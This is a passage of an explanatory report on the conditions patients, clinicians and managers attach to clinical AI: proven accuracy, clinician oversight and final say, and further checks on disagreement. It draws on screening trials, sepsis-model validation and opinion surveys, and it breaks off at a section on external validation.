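# Conditions People Attach to Clinical AI: Accuracy, Clinician Oversight and the Final Say

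## The three conditions and who sets them

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform or make decisions about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. When researchers ask patients, clinicians and health managers about it, they usually say they would accept it if it has been proven accurate, if a clinician oversees it and keeps the final decision, and if a disagreement between the clinician and the software leads to further checks.

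The first two conditions each contain two claims, and one can be true without the other. A system can be accurate enough without anyone having proved it, and a clinician can review every output without having the right to decide. Counting the check on disagreement, a hospital has five things to establish before it can tell a patient that it meets the conditions.

### What clinical AI does today

The best-tested use is in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either that standard reading or reading with AI support. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious spots for them to look at. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The main worry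 was that cancers would be missed and then show up before the next screening round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support was no worse, and it did. Many Swedish regions have begun to use the method.

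Risk prediction uses patient records instead of images. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American health-records company Epic, estimates which hospital patients have or will soon have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hospitals adopted it widely, but it performed poorly in external validation, meaning tests on patients from places or periods not covered by its training data. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI support affects physicians' diagnoses, reports an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Cognizant, reports that the model missed 67% of sepsis patients.

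Some clinics now use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to advise clinicians. At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes of clinical officers (who see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do) as they type. A green signal means no problem, yellow offers guidance on a small one, and red warns of something critical, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). In an earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the diagnoses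 and treatment plans of the officers with the tool to be better, but the trial found no evidence that those officers' patients fared better. Treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that do not clear up, are rare in primary care, and Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, estimates that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

### Accurate enough, and proven so

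"Accurate" can mean more than one thing in screening. In an invented example, a programme screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, and an AI system and a clinician each judge every person.

Three measures describe how well a test performs. Sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill.

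| Invented figures: 10,000 screened, 100 ill | AI | Clinician alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 96% |
| Ill people flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Ill people missed | 10 | 20 |
| Healthy people flagged | 495 | 396 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 585, about 15% | 80 of 476, about 17% |

Most people the AI flags are healthy, which surprises many readers who see "95% specificity". Healthy people outnumber ill ones 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of the 9,900 healthy people produces 495 false alarms, compared with 90 true ones. In a clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 people were ill, the same AI, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 900 ill and 450 healthy people, and its positive predictive value would rise to two thirds. A positive predictive value therefore means little unless the reader knows how common the illness was among the people tested.

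The AI finds ten more ill people than the clinician but raises 99 more false alarms. The clinician gives a higher share of correct answers, 95.8% to 95.0%, but a programme that cleared everybody without examining them would score 99% and find no one. Which of the two is more accurate therefore depends on how many needless recalls one more detected illness is worth, and someone has to decide that. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in breast screening, better sensitivity means fewer cancers that appear between screening rounds and more effective treatment, while false positives cause women anxiety and lead to unnecessary, sometimes invasive, procedures. "Accurate enough" is a judgement about that trade-off, and it needs a comparator, usually the clinicians already doing the work.

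In MASAI, Gommers and colleagues found a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not come with a higher rate of false alarms.

Proof is a separate matter, because a figure measured on one set of patients may not hold for another. A British team tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a sensitivity of 54.1% for the AI and 43.7% for the first human reader, with specificity at 94.3% and 95.2%. These sensitivities are lower than the Swedish ones, probably in part because the team followed the women for 39 months and so counted cancers that appeared long after the screening. The team then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it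 affect care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the threshold, the score above which the software flags a mammogram, needed resetting.

### Reviewed, decided, checked again

Clinician oversight is any arrangement in which a clinician reviews AI output and can change or stop its effect. Final decision authority is the right to decide the patient's care after the AI has given its output. People tend to ask for both together.

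A clinician can review the AI's results without having authority over them. In the invented programme, this would happen if a clinician opened the file of every person the AI flagged, but a protocol sent all 585 for a biopsy regardless of the clinician's opinion. A clinician could also have the authority to remove any name from the list but sign it without opening a file. A patient who had asked for "a doctor in charge" would hardly feel well served by that. Even a clinician who reviews the files and has authority over the list may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to its rejection.

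Real systems divide these powers in ways that survey questions rarely capture. In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, but the software's score determined whether a second radiologist would read it, which is also a decision about the patient's care.

The last claim concerns cases where the AI and the clinician reach different conclusions about the same patient. In the invented programme, this happens when the AI flags someone whom the clinician clears. If the clinician judges independently and that judgement always stands, the programme finds 80 ill people and misses 20, as it would without the AI. The AI can only help if a disagreement sometimes changes what happens next. Using disagreements to trigger a further check, meaning a second reader, test or consultation, is a way to get that benefit while the clinician keeps the final say. The table does not show how many checks the programme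 would need, because that depends on whether the AI and the clinician are wrong about the same people.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who uses the Kenyan tool, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert for his raised heart rate, so she listened with a stethoscope, heard a sign of a possible heart defect, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed it. The decision remained hers throughout. This is one story from a satisfied user, and it doesn't show how many alerts led to no useful finding.

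*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a more formal version, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram above a preset AI risk score went to a consensus conference, even if neither reader had flagged it. Radiologists discuss doubtful cases at these conferences.

### Who asks for them

No single body issued the conditions in this form. They come out of surveys and interviews, many of them with clinicians rather than patients.

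The early synthesis, *Exploring stakeholder attitudes towards AI in clinical practice* (Scott, Carter and Coiera, 2021), reviewed 27 studies published between January 2010 and May 2021. Sixteen dealt with clinicians, eight with patients and other consumers, two with industry professionals and one with health executives. Attitudes were generally positive, provided certain safeguards were in place.

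The reviewers identified ten expectations. Most of the conditions fall under two of them: that AI be accurate, unbiased and trustworthy, and that it improve clinical decisions and outcomes. The others concern efficiency, the relationship between clinician and patient, explainability, professional status, regulatory approval, liability, privacy and fair access. For each expectation, Scott and colleagues listed requirements the software would have to meet. For accuracy, it must give accurate results "in the populations for which they are to be used". For better decisions, it must do at least as well as current care, both in and outside controlled research settings, and come with clinician oversight. The reviewers extrapolated these requirements themselves, and few patients explicitly ask for external validation.

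Over 70% of 804 parents were open to AI tools for their children's care if accuracy was proven and other protections were in place. Most of 107 neurosurgery patients in Britain accepted AI for reading images (66%), planning operations (76%) and warning of complications (73%), provided that the surgeon stayed in control throughout. Clinicians sometimes wanted AI to outperform specialists rather than match them. Of 632 Australian specialists, 64% thought it had to do so for screening and 80% for diagnosis.

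Scott and colleagues found that the groups surveyed wanted the clinician's opinion to prevail when it conflicted with AI advice. The clearest figure comes from 229 patients at a German hospital, more than 60% of whom preferred the physician's opinion in such cases. The synthesis has less evidence that people want a further check. That evidence comes from interviews with 48 American dermatology patients, most of whom thought a skin biopsy was warranted when the AI and the clinician disagreed.

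Scott and colleagues identified several weaknesses that limit how far a hospital can rely on these findings. Only 11 of the 27 studies reported a response rate, and the rates ranged from under 0.1% to 66%. People with strong views are more likely to answer, so low response rates can skew the results. Only ten studies gave respondents a specific definition or example of AI; six used loose words such as "machines", and eleven gave no explanation. A radiologist picturing a tool that measures lesions and a patient picturing a robot doctor could therefore tick the same box and mean different things. The reviewers also warned that stated attitudes may not predict what people do when they encounter a real system.

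The conditions may serve clinicians' interests as well as patients'. The reviewers cite ten of their 27 studies for the wish to preserve professional status and nine for accuracy. A clinician who asks for the final say may be trying to protect patients or the profession, and survey answers don't distinguish the two motives. Qualitative research also draws mostly on health professionals. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Clinical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Hogg, Al-Zubaidy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 111 interview-based and other qualitative studies. Of the 1,721 excerpts taken from them, 70% came from health professionals, 11.4% from patients, carers and the public, and 3.4% from regulators and policy makers.

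The groups overlap on accuracy but also have separate priorities. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* lists accuracy, transparency, privacy and fairness among the top priorities of several groups, and adds personal safety for patients, workflow for clinicians, productivity for administrators and system safety for regulators. An administrator who wants productivity has a reason to cut back on the reviews that patients ask for. According to *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, patients' acceptance depends on personal risk and benefit, feeling in control, and trust in their clinician.

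Patients still want clinicians to be able to overrule AI, as they did in the early surveys. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 56% of American patients were comfortable with AI making decisions a doctor could override, and 9% were comfortable with it making decisions no doctor reviewed.

Hospitals now adopt the conditions as their own rules. Baby Memorial Hospital Group in India signed an agreement with an AI supplier on the principle that the doctor always has the final say. Its chief of medical services, Anup Warrier, went further in The New Indian Express' *AI can assist, but doctors must have the final say*, calling fully autonomous clinical decision-making neither available nor desirable. Whether it is desirable is open to argument, but saying it is unavailable goes too far, at least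 for narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous AI, a system whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case, in 900 people with diabetes. It screened for diabetic eye disease with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and met its preset targets with no specialist checking the images at the point of care.

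## Finding out what patients, the public and clinicians ask for

Most studies in the early synthesis by Scott and colleagues did not define "AI" for participants. Newer surveys are larger, and the better ones specify which task the software does, whether anyone reviews its work, and who can change the result. People's answers depend heavily on these details.

### The task changes the answer

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and asked about eight healthcare tasks one at a time. People could be open to AI doing the task on its own, open to it if a human did a final review, or not open to it at all. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* gives these percentages:

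| Task | Not open to AI | AI with a human's final review | AI on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding an insurance claim | 46 | 38 | 5 |
| Diagnosis | 41 | 47 | 3 |
| Explaining lab results | 31 | 53 | 8 |
| Analysing scans | 26 | 60 | 6 |
| Taking notes at an appointment | 23 | 56 | 13 |
| Ordering repeat prescriptions | 21 | 53 | 17 |
| Scheduling appointments | 18 | 44 | 29 |
| Translation for patients | 12 | 52 | 26 |

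The rest, about a tenth for each task, chose none of these answers.

Half of Americans would accept AI making a diagnosis, but almost all of them (47% of Americans) want a human to do a final review. For scheduling an appointment, 73% would accept AI, including 29% of Americans who would let it work alone. People seem to want review more when a mistake would be more serious, but even for a small task like translation, twice as many want a final review as would do without one.

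A hospital would need more specific wording than Pew's "A human does a final review", which leaves open whether the reviewer is a clinician, whether they look at the evidence themselves, and whether their opinion prevails. The table is therefore good evidence that people want some form of oversight, but weaker evidence that they want a clinician to make the final decision.

CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* says 41% of people don't want AI making a diagnosis "on its own". In Pew's table, those 41% don't want AI making a diagnosis at all, even with a human checking it. Another 47% insist on a human review, so 88% reject AI diagnosing alone. A manager who read only the CBS article might think that more than half of patients would accept an autonomous system, when only 3% would.

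Pew also asked how people would feel if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, and 60% were uncomfortable, 30% comfortable and 10% unsure. These results are hard to compare directly with the 50% who were open to AI making a diagnosis. Pew didn't mention any review in this question, and it asked about comfort, though people agree to many medical procedures that make them uncomfortable.

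### What the doctor's power to override is worth

Thompson reports a Gallup poll of 5,330 US adults, run with the non-profit organisation West Health, that also asked about comfort. In it, 56% were comfortable with AI if a doctor could override it. That is 26 points higher than in the Pew poll, even though Gallup described AI making the decisions and Pew described only a doctor using it. The doctor's power to override the AI is the most obvious explanation, but it may not account for the whole difference because the polls also differ in other ways.

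Gallup's more specific questions support that reading:

| Comfortable with | Medical images | Medication |
|---|---|---|
| AI deciding, if a doctor can override it | 53% | 49% |
| A doctor deciding with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| AI deciding with no doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

Patients are much less comfortable with AI when no doctor is involved. If a doctor can step in, it matters little to them whether the doctor or the AI makes the initial decision. In the invented screening programme, the hospital could let all 585 of the AI's flags stand unless a clinician removed a name, or it could have a clinician decide about each person after seeing the AI's result. Going by Gallup's figures, patients would be about equally comfortable with both. The two may not be equally safe, though, because clinicians may reject fewer of the AI's flags when they have to step in to remove a name than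 when they have to decide every case.

Patients in other countries also want physicians in charge. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. One question asked who should make a diagnosis if an AI were about as accurate as doctors. Most patients (72.9%) wanted AI and physicians to work together, with physicians making the final decision. Another 13.6% wanted the two to have equal authority, though they weren't told what would happen if the AI and physicians disagreed. Only 6.6% wanted physicians to work without AI, while 4.4% wanted AI to diagnose alone and 2.5% wanted a joint diagnosis with AI making the final decision.

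A clear majority of respondents on every continent preferred physician-led diagnosis, from 66.9% in Asia to 79.9% in Australia. Finer comparisons are risky because respondents chose whether to fill in questionnaires that hospital staff handed out or left in waiting rooms, and about half of them were visiting radiology departments. Answers also varied so much between hospitals that Busch and colleagues decided against comparing countries.

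Gallup also surveyed 1,007 clinicians, and 36% of them thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. Thompson compares this with the 56% of patients who said they would be comfortable themselves, calls the difference a 20-point gap, and concludes that patients are more comfortable than their doctors. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the clinicians were guessing what most patients think, not reporting their own comfort. Subtracting the share of clinicians who made that guess from the share of patients who were comfortable also produces a number with no clear meaning. Vaidya (2026) puts it better in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, saying that patients are more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assume.

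Clinicians don't seem very hostile to AI, since 89% of those in the Gallup survey had used it for work in the past year. Primary care doctors mostly looked up medications (78%) or symptoms and conditions (76%), but 53% had also used it to review a patient's test results or images. Only 20% of clinicians had received any formal training on AI, which might help them notice when it is wrong. Patients who find the doctor's power to override AI reassuring are counting on the doctor to notice.

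### How a choice experiment weighs a feature

When a survey covers one condition at a time, people can ask for all of them. Hospitals usually can't meet them all, because clinicians who spend time reviewing AI output have less time for other patients. In a choice experiment, researchers show people options whose features vary at random and ask which they prefer, so people have to give something up.

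Suppose the invented programme asks 2,000 people to choose between two versions of its screening. The versions can differ in two features: whether the AI finds 80 or 90 of the 100 ill people, and whether a clinician reviews the results. The calculation goes like this (all figures invented):

1. For every version, a computer sets each feature at random, as if by tossing a coin.
2. Each person picks one version from their pair. Across 2,000 pairs, people see 4,000 versions and pick 2,000.
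3. The researcher takes the 2,000 or so versions with a clinician and finds that people picked 1,200 of them, or 60%. Of the 2,000 without a clinician, they picked 800, or 40%.
4. The difference, 20 percentage points, is the weight of having a clinician.

Because the coin toss decided which versions had a clinician, those versions were on average as accurate as the others, so accuracy can't explain the 20 points. Researchers call the result an average marginal component effect because it averages over the values of the other features.

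The same method gives a weight for accuracy. If people picked 55% of the versions that find 90 ill people and 45% of those that find 80, accuracy would weigh 10 points, half as much as the clinician. But this weight depends on the accuracy levels the researcher chose, because a choice experiment measures the weight of a particular change in a feature, and a bigger change usually weighs more. If the worse version had found only 40 ill people, many more respondents would have avoided it, and accuracy might have weighed more than the clinician.

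*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run with 3,000 US adults in December 2024. Participants imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a medical facility where a booth photographs the rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Each person compared six pairs of visits, which produced 36,000 observations. All visits cost the same, and six features varied at random. The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a visit.

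| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about the same as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
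| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known medical centre | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues write that people were "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit with a clinician, but the figure is a difference between two probabilities, so it means 18.4 percentage points. If half the visits had a clinician, as random assignment should ensure, people chose about 59% of the visits with one and 41% of those without. People were therefore about 45% more likely to choose a visit with a clinician than one without.

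The effect looks larger still in pairs where only one visit had a clinician. In about half of all pairs, both visits had a clinician or neither did, so this couldn't affect the choice. For the average effect to be 18.4 points, people must have chosen the visit with the clinician about 68% of the time in the other half. In roughly a third of those pairs they chose the visit without one, presumably because it was better in some other way.

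People want accuracy to be proven as well as high, but in the results on approval and certification, they gave the least weight to certification by the local hospital. Yet a local check may be the most important one for them. A national approval wouldn't have revealed, for example, that Google's mammography system needed a new threshold at the British sites.

Telling people that the AI had learned from disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients made them no less likely to choose a visit than telling them nothing about the data. This result is harder to interpret, because people did prefer representative data. Perhaps they assume the data are unrepresentative unless told otherwise, in which case a hospital with representative data has a good reason to say so publicly.

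### Does accuracy matter more than the clinician?

Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered more than anything else they tested, including the clinician. Kuppanda (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Constructs Influencing Patient Perceptions of Use of AI in Medical Imaging Analysis*, a review of 59 studies. Human involvement came up in 48 of them, more often than any other factor, and the review found that accuracy did not override patients' preference for it. The finding that 72.9% of hospital patients wanted physicians to make the final decision seems to support Kuppanda's conclusion, especially if they would have accepted slightly lower accuracy in return.

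The question about who should decide told patients to suppose that the AI was about as accurate as doctors, so they didn't have to give up any accuracy to keep the physician in charge. A different question in the same survey asked them to weigh accuracy against being able to follow the software's reasoning. In response, 70.2% preferred an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and a comprehensible decision path to one with "a higher accuracy" and an incomprehensible path. Busch and colleagues describe this as accepting a slight loss of accuracy, although the question didn't specify how much. The result is evidence that patients want explanations, but it doesn't directly show who they think should decide.

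Patients' answers to another question in the survey suggest that the assumed accuracy matters a lot. When the questionnaire described a "highly accurate" AI, 42.9% of patients agreed that they would trust it to make a vital decision for them, and 29.9% disagreed. When it described an AI that matched doctors, only 6.9% wanted the AI to make the final decision or diagnose alone. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because trusting a system isn't the same as preferring it, but they come from the same group of patients, so differences in who answered can't explain much of the gap.

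The choice experiment's baseline also narrows the conflict. The experiment measures every performance effect against an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly install. More than half of the 32.5 points (19.1) comes from getting the AI up to a general practitioner's level. Improving it from there to better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician present. So people care most about accuracy when they might get a bad system. Once the AI is as good as a general practitioner, they care more about having a clinician present than about further gains in accuracy, which fits the hospital patients' answers well.

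Adding the effects together gives a rough prediction. An AI better than a specialist, with no clinician present, scores 32.5 points. An AI as good as a general practitioner, with a clinician present, scores 37.5, so it should be narrowly preferred. This assumes that a clinician's presence adds the same value however good the AI is, which can't be confirmed from the averages that Bracic and colleagues published. Patients might well care less about a clinician's presence when the AI outperforms specialists. A hospital would want to know whether they do before reducing clinician review, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

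Differences in nationality between the samples probably don't explain the remaining conflict, because 73.9% of the North American patients in the hospital survey preferred physician-led decisions, almost the same share as in the whole sample. Circumstances might matter more, since Busch and colleagues surveyed people in hospitals, while Bracic and colleagues asked an online panel to imagine a rash. A rash is a moderate risk, and people might weigh the same features differently for cancer.

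The two studies also measured different kinds of human involvement. The choice experiment described the clinician only as "present during the visit". Bracic and colleagues meant this feature to represent oversight, but respondents were not told that the clinician would check the diagnosis or could overrule it. Some may have wanted a second opinion on the rash, while others may have wanted somebody to talk to.

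Contact with a doctor is probably part of what patients want when they ask for a doctor in charge. In Pew's survey, 47% of Americans thought AI would make the relationship between patients and doctors worse, and only 10% thought it would improve. They were slightly optimistic about the accuracy of diagnoses, which 29% expected to improve and 24% expected to get worse. Among the hospital patients, 61.8% worried that AI would reduce contact between physicians and patients. A radiologist who checks every AI result from another building provides clinician oversight, but this doesn't help patients who mainly want contact with a doctor. A hospital that promises "a doctor in charge" should find out whether its patients mean oversight or contact.

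### Who is less willing, and whether acceptance is falling

In Pew Research Center's *Adults with more education and higher incomes are slightly more comfortable*, 30% of Americans were comfortable with their doctor using AI, but the share varied widely between groups. It was 43% among people with high incomes and 22% among those with low incomes, and 41% among postgraduates and 25% among people with no more than a high school education. Men were more likely to be comfortable than women (36% compared with 24%), and adults aged 65 or over were more likely to be comfortable than those under 30 (34% compared with 23%).

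The 43-country survey also found a gap between men and women, with 59.1% of men and 55.6% of women viewing AI in medicine positively. In the choice experiment, women trusted the AI visits less overall, but the features affected their trust about as much as they affected men's. This suggests that women start with less trust but want the same safeguards, so a hospital would have no reason to design different ones for them.

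Age is less consistently linked to attitudes. The hospital survey found no significant link between age and people's general attitude to AI in medicine, whereas younger Americans are clearly warier than older ones. Kuppanda also found inconsistent results for age, sex and education across the imaging studies. A hospital therefore can't assume that its younger patients will be more willing to accept AI.

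Health made a bigger difference than any of these. Of the hospital patients who described their health as very poor, 56% had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7% of those who described it as very good. The group in very poor health had only 199 people, and Busch and colleagues suggest that depression or bad experiences of care might explain some of the difference. But these are the people most likely to have AI involved in serious decisions about them. Surveys of the general public include few of them, and even hospital surveys miss patients who are too ill to fill in a form.

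By contrast, people who said they knew more about AI tended to view it more positively. Of the self-described experts, 83.3% had a positive view, compared with 38.0% of people who had never heard of AI. But people who like a technology also tend to read about it, and a one-time survey can't separate that from the effect of learning, so these figures don't show that giving patients a leaflet would improve their views.

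The clearest sign of a decline in openness to AI comes from a January 2026 poll of 1,007 US adults. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), which commissioned it, reports that 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. The margin of error is 3.5 points, so if the 2024 sample was about as large, a 10-point drop is too big to be due to chance. Ravi Tripathi, the centre's chief health informatics officer, attributes the drop to the usual cycle of hype, an explanation the poll did not test, and expects openness to recover over the next two to five years.

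Pew's surveys show no such drop in the population as a whole. IT-Online's *Americans uncomfortable with AI in healthcare* (2023) describes an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults, in which 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for things like diagnosis and treatment. The 2026 figure is also 60%. The share who said they were comfortable fell from 39% to 30%, but in 2026 another 10% said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the earlier survey said they were either comfortable or uncomfortable. Some of the unsure group might have said they were comfortable if they had been made to choose. The wording also changed, from a provider who "relied on" AI to a doctor who "used" it.

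Pew also asked in both surveys whether AI would lead to better or worse health for patients. The overall share expecting better health barely changed, from 38% in the earlier survey to 37% in 2026, but adults under 30 became more pessimistic than those aged 65 or over, reversing the earlier pattern. The share of adults under 30 expecting worse health rose from 29% to 45%. Among those aged 65 or over, it fell from 33% to 26%, while the share expecting better health rose from 34% to 42%. Pessimism also grew by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 points among Black adults.

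### How far to trust the answers

Of the 59 imaging studies that Kuppanda reviewed, 49 used hypothetical AI, meaning that patients never saw its output and it had no influence on their care. The measuring instruments were also often weak. Twenty studies relied on new, unvalidated questionnaires, and only four used a choice experiment or something similar. More than half of the 59 studies took place in Europe.

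Human involvement came up in 48 studies, but that number depends partly on what researchers decided to ask. A study can also count towards the 48 by mentioning human involvement, without showing that patients would give up anything to get it.

Kuppanda checked whether the findings differed when the AI was real. In the ten studies where patients saw the AI's results or their clinicians used them, the five most common factors were the same as in the hypothetical studies, in a slightly different order. This gives some support to the hypothetical studies, because it shows that the same concerns come up with real AI. It can't show that as many people would accept the software, or that they would give each condition as much weight when the scan was their own.

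The Ohio State poll seems to offer another check, based on how people use AI at home. According to Ohio State Wexner Medical Center, 51% of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. If that were true of all adults, half the country would already be ignoring the condition the public asks hospitals to meet.

The 51% in the Ohio State poll almost certainly covers only AI users, not all adults. SSRS, the polling firm that ran the survey, published the same results under the headline *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI*. In February 2026, a month after the Ohio State poll, 49% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they ever used an AI chatbot, and in June 51% did. For the Ohio State figure to cover all adults, practically every chatbot user in America would have to have made an important health decision this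 way. If it covers only AI users, and about half of adults use AI, the share of all adults is around a quarter.

Other polling also finds people acting on tools they don't much trust. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that about 14 million US adults, roughly one in twenty, had skipped a visit to a provider after using AI. Yet only 4% of those who used AI for health information strongly trusted its accuracy. Most use was less drastic, and 59% of these users did research with it before seeing a doctor.

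None of this proves that people were insincere when they asked for a doctor's oversight. Typing symptoms into a chatbot is quick and private, and the user can still see a doctor afterwards. Money also comes into it. In a survey that West Health ran with Gallup in late 2025, 32% of adults earning less than $24,000 a year said they used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. (These are probably shares of people who had used AI for health questions, not of everyone in the income group.)

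Surveys about clinical AI mostly leave out cost and waiting times. In the choice experiment, all visits cost the same and nobody had to wait longer to see a clinician. Yet Kuppanda found studies in which some patients would accept less human involvement in exchange for shorter waits or lower costs, and others in which patients would accept delay or expense to keep it. Some of the demand for a clinician therefore comes from people who expect one to be available. Bracic and colleagues point out that if patients insist on a clinician, AI can do less for places that have too few of them.

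In Pew's June survey, 46% of Americans didn't know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, CBS News reports. According to Pew Research Center, 63% wanted a greater say in whether AI is used in their healthcare, while 21% were comfortable with the say they have.

A hospital can get better answers than these by asking its own patients about its own system. The invented programme could tell people that its AI finds 90 of every 100 ill people and wrongly flags 495 healthy ones, describe what the clinician does with each result, and say how much longer the wait would be if a clinician reviewed everybody. It should ask about false alarms separately. In the 43-country survey, 46.5% of patients preferred an AI that misses almost nothing but often raises false alarms, and 36.3% preferred one that almost never raises them but sometimes misses a diagnosis. The questionnaire gave no numbers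 for "often" or "sometimes", and some people in the larger group might change their minds if they learned that about 85% of the people flagged in the invented programme are healthy. The hospital could then ask the same questions of people who have just been screened, and offer some of them a real choice between a quick result and a reviewed one.

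## Turning the demand for accuracy into tests a system must pass

Patients who ask for accurate AI rarely say how accurate it must be, but specialists have been more definite. In the Australian survey of 632 specialists, 64% wanted AI to outperform the average specialist at screening and 80% at diagnosis (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021, *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*). About a fifth of the radiologists and dermatologists, and a tenth of the eye specialists, would accept a screening system only if it made fewer errors than the best specialist.

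Respondents held AI to a higher standard in diagnosis than in screening, which seems odd because a specialist would check its diagnoses. Perhaps they thought a specialist gains little from advice worse than their own opinion, whereas a screening system can reach people nobody would otherwise examine. Respondents ranked better access to screening as AI's greatest advantage. But the survey dates from 2019, 81% of respondents had never used AI in their clinical work, and response rates ranged from 5% in the radiologists' college to 20% in the eye specialists' college.

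A small Danish poll also found a stricter standard for software. According to *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 44 staff of a hospital radiology department would on average tolerate mistakes in 11.3% of human reports on knee arthritis, but in only 6.8% of AI reports. The stricter standard makes some sense because a software fault repeats at every hospital that uses the software. But if human readers really did make mistakes in 11% of reports, a hospital that rejected an AI with a 9% error rate would end up with more mistakes.

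### What a claim of accuracy has to specify

Before a hospital can test whether an AI is "better than the average specialist", it has to name a comparator, a patient group, a threshold and a weight for each kind of error. In the invented screening programme, for example, the AI finds more ill people than the clinician but doesn't make fewer errors overall.

The clinicians who serve as the comparator should judge the same patients as the AI, with the information they normally have. The patient group matters because positive predictive value depends on how common the illness is. Suppose the programme moves to a region where only 20 of 10,000 people are ill, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

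| Invented figures: 10,000 screened | AI, 100 ill | Clinician, 100 ill | AI, 20 ill | Clinician, 20 ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 90 | 80 | 18 | 16 |
| Healthy people flagged | 495 | 396 | 499 | 399 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 17% | 3.5% | 3.9% |

In the second region, only about one in 29 people the AI flags is ill.

The table also shows that the AI's higher sensitivity brings more false alarms. In the region with 100 ill people, the AI raises about ten more false alarms for each extra illness it finds. In the region with 20, it finds two more illnesses and raises 100 more false alarms, or 50 for each extra illness. A hospital willing to accept up to 20 false alarms for each extra illness found should prefer the AI in the first region and the clinician in the second.

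Lowering the threshold makes the software flag more people, both ill and healthy, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The area under the curve (AUC), which suppliers often quote, summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so a hospital can't use it to determine how the software will perform at the threshold it uses. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for detecting sepsis, recommends reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value at the alert threshold alongside the AUC.

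### External validation and the Epic Sepsis Model

External validation compares the finished system's output with what turned out to be true for patients whose data were not used to build it. Because a team can use old records, this is usually the quickest and cheapest test, and it puts no patient at risk.

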